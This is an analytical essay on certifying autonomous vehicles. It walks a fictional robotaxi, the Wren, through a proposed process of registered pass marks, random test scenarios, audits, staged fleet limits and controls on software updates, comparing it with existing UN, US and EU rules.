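No country has run the same driving test with public money in one place and private money in another, and the programmes differ in nearly every other way. Singapore uses its test to decide who may use the road, while PRISSMA's was a research exercise, so Singapore's greater influence may come from its legal power rather than better design.

Companies use the German scenario method because it saves them work, so its adoption is not a measure of safety, and nobody has shown that companies using it have fewer crashes. Among these programmes, only the American and European crash ratings have a documented link between test scores and road deaths, and that link concerns crash protection, not how the car drives.

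PRISSMA's slow uptake might mean that its tests were poor, or only that Europe had few driverless cars to approve in 2024. Waymo's safety record, built largely with private money, doesn't show that public tests are unnecessary, because its parent company, Alphabet, can pay for years of testing before a car earns anything. Public tracks and scenarios are more likely to help a small company with one prototype, but much less evidence has been published about such companies.

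## What a rigorous certification process would need

No country combines the strongest parts of the four positions in one process. Suppose the United States did, and a new company applied to run a two-seat robotaxi called the Wren in Sacramento, California. The company, the car and the figures about them are fictional, but most of the steps have a precedent in car regulation or elsewhere.

### What the company claims, and where

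The company first declares its operating domain: streets in central Sacramento with speed limits up to 45 mph, day or night, in dry weather or rain, whenever a person could see at least 150 metres ahead. Sacramento gets thick fog in winter, so the cars would stay in the depot on some mornings.

It then makes three claims that outsiders can check. The Wren will fail fewer than 1 in 100 of the pedestrian scenarios that a good driver could handle. It will drive past no more than 8 of every 100,000 stopped school buses. It will have fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving on the same streets, who have 4 per million miles.

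Without this step, a company could collect its evidence on quiet suburban roads and use it to open a service downtown. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport department, distinguishes the conditions a vehicle is designed for from the place where it will run. Under its proposals, a company could not test in Greenwich and Coventry and then start a service in Milton Keynes, where the vehicle had never driven. The report dealt mainly with low-speed vehicles. Its rule seems right for a company with no record, but now looks too strict for one like Waymo, whose injury rate differs fairly little between cities.

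Writing the claims takes engineers a few weeks, at the company's expense. The UN rules require a description of the domain and evidence for the safety claims, and California asks for the domain in permit applications. Federal law has no such requirement.

### Pass marks before results

Next, the company enters its test plan in a public register before anyone runs an official test. For the pedestrian claim, it has to choose how many runs to make and how many failures to allow. Assuming the runs are independent, each plan in the table has about a 95% chance of rejecting a car that fails 1 run in 100.

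| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing for a car that fails 1 run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

A test that allows no failures would, about a quarter of the time, reject a car whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit, so the company chooses a test of 628 runs that allows up to 2 failures.

The plan can change until the first official run, though the register keeps the old versions. After that, nobody can change the pass mark for runs already made. If a scenario is faulty, the regulator can correct it for the next round but must publish the reason. Corrections will probably be needed, as they were with NHTSA's braking standard. The register also holds the limits in the company's safety case, such as how often remote assistants may give a wrong answer.

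A public, dated test plan stops a company from choosing the pass mark to suit the result. Filing one costs almost nothing, but the company may then publicly fail its own standard. Companies would pay for their own plans, and taxpayers would fund the research behind shared pass marks, which no company would do alone. No current regime appears to require a public, dated plan for testing how a car drives. NHTSA's braking standard comes closest, because the agency published the pass marks years before carmakers had to meet them.

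### Drawing the scenarios

The regulator publishes types of scenarios, with ranges for speed, distance, light and clothing. The company submits the exact version of its software with a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. A computer draws 628 scenarios only after this submission, because a company that saw them earlier could tune the car to them. The scenarios stay sealed until the track crew needs them.

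The crew stages a tenth of the test runs on closed streets in Sacramento, at hours the regulator picks, because a car could easily detect that it is on a test track.

HORIBA MIRA recommends recording more than collisions. If the car fails to notice a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nobody is hurt, but the same failure could injure her if she stepped out. If 1 pedestrian in 20 steps out, counting missed detections reveals the fault about 20 times as quickly as counting collisions. It also suggests that where a crash is unavoidable, assessors should check whether the car reduced the impact as much as a human driver would have.

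At six runs an hour, 628 runs take about 13 working days. If the track, dummies and crew cost $30,000 a day, the company pays about $400,000. Public money pays for the scenario families, and governments could share that cost. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario information, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN rules let authorities run tests they choose themselves, but do not require any to be drawn at random. China has gone further towards fixed requirements. It published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

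### A register of every attempt

The register lists every official attempt, including the ones the car fails. It is hard to decide what counts as an attempt, because engineers run their software through a simulator millions of times while they build it. If they had to publish each run, the useful entries would be hard to find, and the engineers would have a reason to stop looking for faults.

Before each round on the track, the company declares whether it is practice or evidence. Practice rounds stay private, but the company can never cite them to support a claim. Evidence rounds go in the register as soon as the company books them, and their results are added later, whatever they are.

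Each entry in the register gives the software's fingerprint, the version of the test plan, the place, the weather and the outcome of every run. The crew may cancel a run only for reasons listed in the plan, such as a gust that moves the dummy more than 20 centimetres, and it has to log the instrument readings. Otherwise the crew could dismiss any collision by claiming that the dummy was in the wrong place. Tracks send their results straight to the register, and inspectors can compare the entries with the tracks' invoices.

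The Wren fails its first round. It hits the dummy in 6 of 628 runs, 5 of them at night on wet roads when a child steps out from behind a van. Engineers find that reflections from wet asphalt cause the software to make errors, and they retrain it. The regulator draws 628 new scenarios, and this time the Wren fails once. If it still failed at its earlier rate, it would have had less than a 2% chance of failing at most once.

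If the company had changed nothing, the regulator would have combined the two rounds. The total would have been 7 failures in 1,256 runs, one too many to pass at the same level of confidence. This rule removes the advantage of repeating the test until a round passes by luck.

Running the register might cost a few million dollars a year, at a guess. Taxpayers should pay, because most of the benefit goes to passengers, insurers and researchers. A failed round could bring companies bad publicity and help people who sue them. The register could limit this harm by showing the number of attempts immediately and the details only after the regulator has decided on the application. Drug regulators have long had something similar, but no car regulator appears to.

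### Whether the simulator matches the road

Testing the school-bus claim takes far more encounters than anyone could stage, so most of the evidence comes from simulation. To find out how far to trust the simulator, the company runs 60 of the pedestrian scenarios both on the track and in simulation. It submits the simulator's predictions before the track tests, because engineers who have seen the real results can adjust a simulator to match them.

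On dry roads, the predicted gap between the stopped car and the dummy is accurate to within 20 centimetres. On wet roads, the real car stops 1.1 metres closer than predicted. The regulator lets the company keep using the simulator but requires it to count every simulated wet-road stop with a gap under 1.5 metres as a collision. Of 20,000 simulated wet-road stops, 90 now count as failures, or 0.45%, which is still within the claimed limit of 1 in 100.

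Even if simulated braking matches real braking, that is no evidence that simulated school buses look like real ones to the car's cameras, so the company has to compare those separately. The company pays for all this work, which is mostly engineers' time and a few days on the track.

The UN rules already require this kind of proof, and US law does not.

### The audit

The company pays a fee to the regulator, which picks and pays the auditors, as Levine proposed for his panel of experts. The auditors can read the register, software records and fault reports. They look for hazards the scenario families leave out.

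One of them asks what the Wren does if it calls a remote assistant and nobody answers. The company plans to have one assistant for every 60 cars, so on a busy Friday evening a car could stand in the road for up to 90 seconds waiting for help. No track test would have shown this. The company hires more assistants and limits the number of cars in service when too few assistants are on shift. The UN drafters may fill the same gap in their own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 Britain suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when it doesn't get the remote support it expects.

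Auditors also need a way to check each requirement. Britain has pointed out that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The drafting group has until January 2029 to propose changes.

Five auditors working for four months at $25,000 a month each would cost $500,000. The company's own paperwork would probably cost more. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), which is mainly about computer chips, argues that the main cost of safety certification is engineering work, such as writing safety cases, undergoing audits and recertifying after updates, and that people wrongly think of certification as a hardware problem. Britain and its approval agency have raised the idea of saving money by approving a driving system as a separate unit, so that a supplier selling it to several carmakers doesn't need a full assessment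 for each model. They also warned that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

### Two hundred cars first

After the audit, the Wren can carry passengers without a safety driver, but only in small numbers. The register already lists the conditions for increasing those numbers.

| Step | Most cars allowed | Miles to complete | Condition for moving on |
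|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.2 million | No more than 1 injury crash |
| 2 | 1,000 | Another 6 million | No more than 6 injury crashes |
| 3 | 4,000 | Another 24 million | No more than 1 crash with a serious injury or death |

If each car drives 100 miles a day, each step takes 60 days once all the cars are in service. Human drivers would have about 5 injury crashes over the distance driven in step 1 and 24 over that in step 2. Step 3 counts serious injuries instead, because by then the fleet drives far enough to count them. Human drivers would cause about 5 over that distance. A car only as safe as a human driver would pass step 1 about 5% of the time.

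A car five times as safe as a human driver would still have a 25% chance of missing the first target by bad luck. If that happens, the plan could let the same 200 cars continue to 2 million miles. The fleet could then grow if those cars have had no more than 3 injury crashes. The company has to register this second check at the start, because a company that could check as often as it liked would eventually pass by luck.

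The reports have to cover more than crashes. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to collect data on miles driven, whether the car had left its operating domain, and whether it was using remote assistance. Without the mileage, crash counts can't show whether a car is getting safer. In the group's January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

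Limited release protects people from a fault that every earlier test missed. If the Wren really had 20 injury crashes per million miles, 200 cars would have their second within about five days. If each car would have contributed $50 a day, holding 800 cars back for 60 days costs the company $2.4 million in lost business, more than the testing and audit together.

Some regimes already limit vehicle numbers, though not in quite this way. The EU at first approved fully automated vehicles only in small series. The European Commission later allowed automated parking systems in unlimited numbers, after adding safety requirements and test scenarios for them, because cars move very slowly in car parks. US exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and a good record doesn't raise that limit. California issues permits in stages, ending with public service. Bempong's *Proposing the Standardized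 Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation and Deployment (SAVED) Framework* recommends independent federal evaluation before deployment, along with pilot programmes limited in time and area. It doesn't specify what results would let a pilot expand.

### Stopping the cars

The regulator can suspend all or part of the service, and the register lists the likely triggers. For example, two school-bus violations in a week would keep the Wren off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day until the company showed that a repair worked. Waymo was free to refuse a similar request from Austin's school district in 2025.

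Partial suspension makes it easier for an official to act early, because closing a whole service over two incidents would seem excessive. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, which it did. Two months later the department suspended Cruise's permits.

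Stopping a fleet can be dangerous. If 1,000 cars stopped where they were, they would block ambulances, so the company needs a rehearsed way to clear the streets. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The power to suspend has few drawbacks in itself, but a mistaken suspension would cost the company money and leave its passengers without a ride, so the company should have a right to a hearing within days. European authorities and some American states already have a similar power, whereas NHTSA generally has to investigate before it can order a recall.

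### How three regimes treat updates

Six months after step 3, the company wants to replace the software that predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a change of this kind. The new version may well be better overall, but nearly all the evidence for the Wren concerns the old version.

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in January 2021, covers software updates to vehicles in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates before it can get type approval. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, a carmaker needs up-to-date proof of the software version installed on each vehicle type, and of whether an update affects the approval. If it does, the manufacturer applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval, according to Zastrow's (2021) slides for the carmaker Stellantis. Other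 updates can be released without that step.

The regulation therefore depends on how the manufacturer classifies its updates. An update that raises the car's top speed is easy to classify. The Wren's new prediction software is harder, because it leaves the car's speed, sensors and operating domain unchanged but could change how it behaves near every school bus in the city. The UN drafting group has listed "system updates and thresholds" as work for its next phase. Countries also don't fully trust one another's audits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations opposed automatically recognising each other's certificates for these management systems.

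The US Food and Drug Administration deals with the problem by approving some changes in advance. Since 2022 the law has let it approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device, and it finished guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests it will use, the results that count as a pass, and the risks. The company can release the retrained version without a new application if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old version. A change outside the plan usually needs a new application.

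The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, though it leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law. A "substantial modification" requires another assessment, but changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, examines which changes count as substantial in systems that keep changing.

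Approving changes in advance works well for stroke software because doctors can label each scan, so a company can test a new version against known answers. Driving has fewer known answers. For example, a plan can easily specify how often the Wren may pass a stopped bus, but not how politely it should merge.

In October 2026 the Netherlands argued at the UN for much lighter treatment. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes that carmakers run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would regulate carmakers' processes, so they would not need test procedures specific to AI products or have to re-approve model updates.

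The Dutch are right that re-approving every update would be a mistake. Suppose the Wren had a fault that injured one person every 2 million miles, and a fleet of 2,000 cars had to wait 90 days for approval of the repair. The cars would drive 18 million miles in that time and injure about nine people. Officials would also struggle to keep up with a company that changes its software every month.

But Waymo already had a safety committee and a published approach to safety cases when it released the update that caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. A good process reduces the number of such mistakes, but somebody still has to check the product. If a company tests against pass marks it registered earlier, an official doesn't need to approve each result, which avoids most of the delay that worries the Dutch.

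### The Wren's update

In the assembled process, the company registers a change plan with its first application. The plan, an idea borrowed from the medical field, sorts changes by what they could affect.

| Change | Example | What happens before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new restriction | Avoiding roads likely to flood | A quick check, and a report to the regulator the same day | The company |
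| A change within the plan | New prediction software | Tests against the registered pass marks, then release to a few cars | The company, if the car passes |
| A change outside the plan | Driving in fog, or with fewer sensors | New evidence for every claim the change affects | The regulator |

Restrictions should take effect before they are checked, because a company that has found a danger should be able to act within hours. They still need to be checked afterward, because keeping cars off a freeway sends them onto streets with more pedestrians.

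The new prediction software falls within the plan. The company replays 12,000 recorded encounters with stopped school buses, including some where a car was waiting beside the bus. The old software would have driven past a bus once, and the new version 9 times. That is 75 per 100,000 encounters, above the registered limit of 2 for wrong decisions by the software, so the company can't release the update.

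Engineers repair the software, and the next version makes no mistakes in the 12,000 recordings. By the rule of three, that only rules out mistake rates above 25 per 100,000. To support a limit of 2 per 100,000, the company also needs 150,000 simulated encounters without a mistake, newly drawn for each test so that the software doesn't learn a fixed set.

The company then sends the update to 100 of its 2,000 cars for ten school days. If each car meets one stopped bus a day and the update still has a fault that appears at 1 bus in 200, the company would expect about 5 violations and could return those cars to the old version. Releasing the update to the whole fleet would have led to about 100 violations in the same ten days.

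The company has to compare each version with both the previous version and the one the regulator approved. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends showing that a new version is as safe as the last, with controls for reversing an update and dated evidence for each version. Those are sensible rules, but comparing each version only with the last would let small losses add up. If each update made the car 5% more dangerous, a change few tests could detect, the car would be about 2.7 times as dangerous after 20 updates.

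A company has to update its safety case before it updates its cars. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) maintains that a vehicle's safety argument should stay valid for as long as the vehicle is in service, and relies mainly on evidence from the road to keep it up to date. For the Wren, the company would replace the evidence about software decisions and keep the evidence about remote assistants, unless the new software version calls them more often.

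This division doesn't work for an end-to-end system, in which retraining one model can change everything the car does. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of such a system from the British company Wayve, lists analysis of each change and repeated scenario tests among the work needed after an update. A cautious rule would require rerunning every scenario family after any retraining. That would be practical in simulation, but on a track, 628 runs after each monthly update would take about 157 working days a year.

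Companies would therefore want to rerun only some of the track tests. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) addresses how to choose them well. The regulator could accept the company's choice and add 60 tests drawn at random, in case there is a fault somewhere the company didn't expect.

### Where the positions agree

The table compares the assembled process with three existing sets of rules. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force.

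| Stage | UN Regulation No. 185 | Present US law | DO-178C (aircraft software) | The four positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared domain and claims | Required | Some state permits | Written requirements | Mostly agree |
| Pass marks registered first | No public register | Only in federal equipment standards | Plans first, but private | Dispute |
| Random draws | Authority may choose its own tests | Small ranges in the braking standard | No | Dispute |
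| Register of attempts | No | No | Private records, open to the authority | Dispute |
| Proof that simulation matches reality | Required | No | Checks on tools that replace other checks | Mostly agree |
| Independent audit | Required | No | Independent checks, more at higher levels | Dispute |
| Limited release | Monitoring, but no cap | Cap on exempted vehicles, and staged permits in some states | No | Dispute |
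| Power to suspend | Authority can withdraw approval | Federal recalls, state permits | Left to the aviation authority | Agree on recalls, dispute earlier action |
| Updates | Left largely to Regulation No. 156 | No approval | Repeat the affected checks | Dispute |

Most of the disputes are about whether an outsider should be able to hold a car back before it carries passengers. Supporters of self-certification would accept published scenarios, which Owens wants NHTSA to produce faster, but would reject the audit and the cap on numbers. Koopman argues against relying on tests alone, which is compatible with registered pass marks as long as the audit stays.

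Congress would have to pass a law to create this process. A rule that allows 2 failures in 628 random draws might not be objective enough for a federal standard, but it would be easier to defend as a condition of a licence.

### Whether it would delay safer cars

Critics could fairly say that delaying a good robotaxi leads to more crashes, because people drive those miles instead. Suppose the Wren has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, against 4 for human drivers. If the company had 1,000 cars ready, the limit of 200 in step 1 would prevent the Wren from driving 4.8 million miles over 60 days. People driving those miles would have about 15 more injury crashes than the Wren.

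Suppose the tests and the audit missed a fault, and the Wren really has 12 injury crashes per million miles. The company takes eight weeks to find and repair it, the same time Waymo took for its first school-bus fix. In that time, the extra 800 cars would have about 36 more injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. On these figures, the limit prevents more crashes than it causes only if the chance of such a fault is above about 30%.

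That chance seems too high for a company with a long record, so the objection is a serious one against a limit that applies equally to every company. The calculation supports the critics less for a new company, because it assumes that the company could build 1,000 cars at once and that every robotaxi trip replaces a drive by a person, when some replace a bus ride or a walk. It also leaves out rare fatal faults and the damage one company's crash can do to other companies. In Consumer Reports' December 2024 survey, 68% of adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones and 3% wanted less strict ones, although the question didn't mention the downsides of delay.

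The limits can depend on how much evidence a company has. A company with Waymo's 271 million miles could enter a new city with similar weather at step 3, while the Wren starts at step 1. Each step ends after a set number of miles rather than on a set date, so a company that drives more finishes sooner.

Staged release is also much faster than proving safety before launch. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before opening to the public, which would take 200 cars almost 38 years at 100 miles a day. Under the staged process, the Wren carries its first passengers about six months after the company applies. Those six months include the failed first round and the repair, because the audit runs at the same time.

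The regulator could still cause delays by working slowly, so the law could give it 90 days to decide after the last test round and the audit report. If it missed the deadline without giving a reason, the first 200 cars could start, but the regulator could still suspend them.
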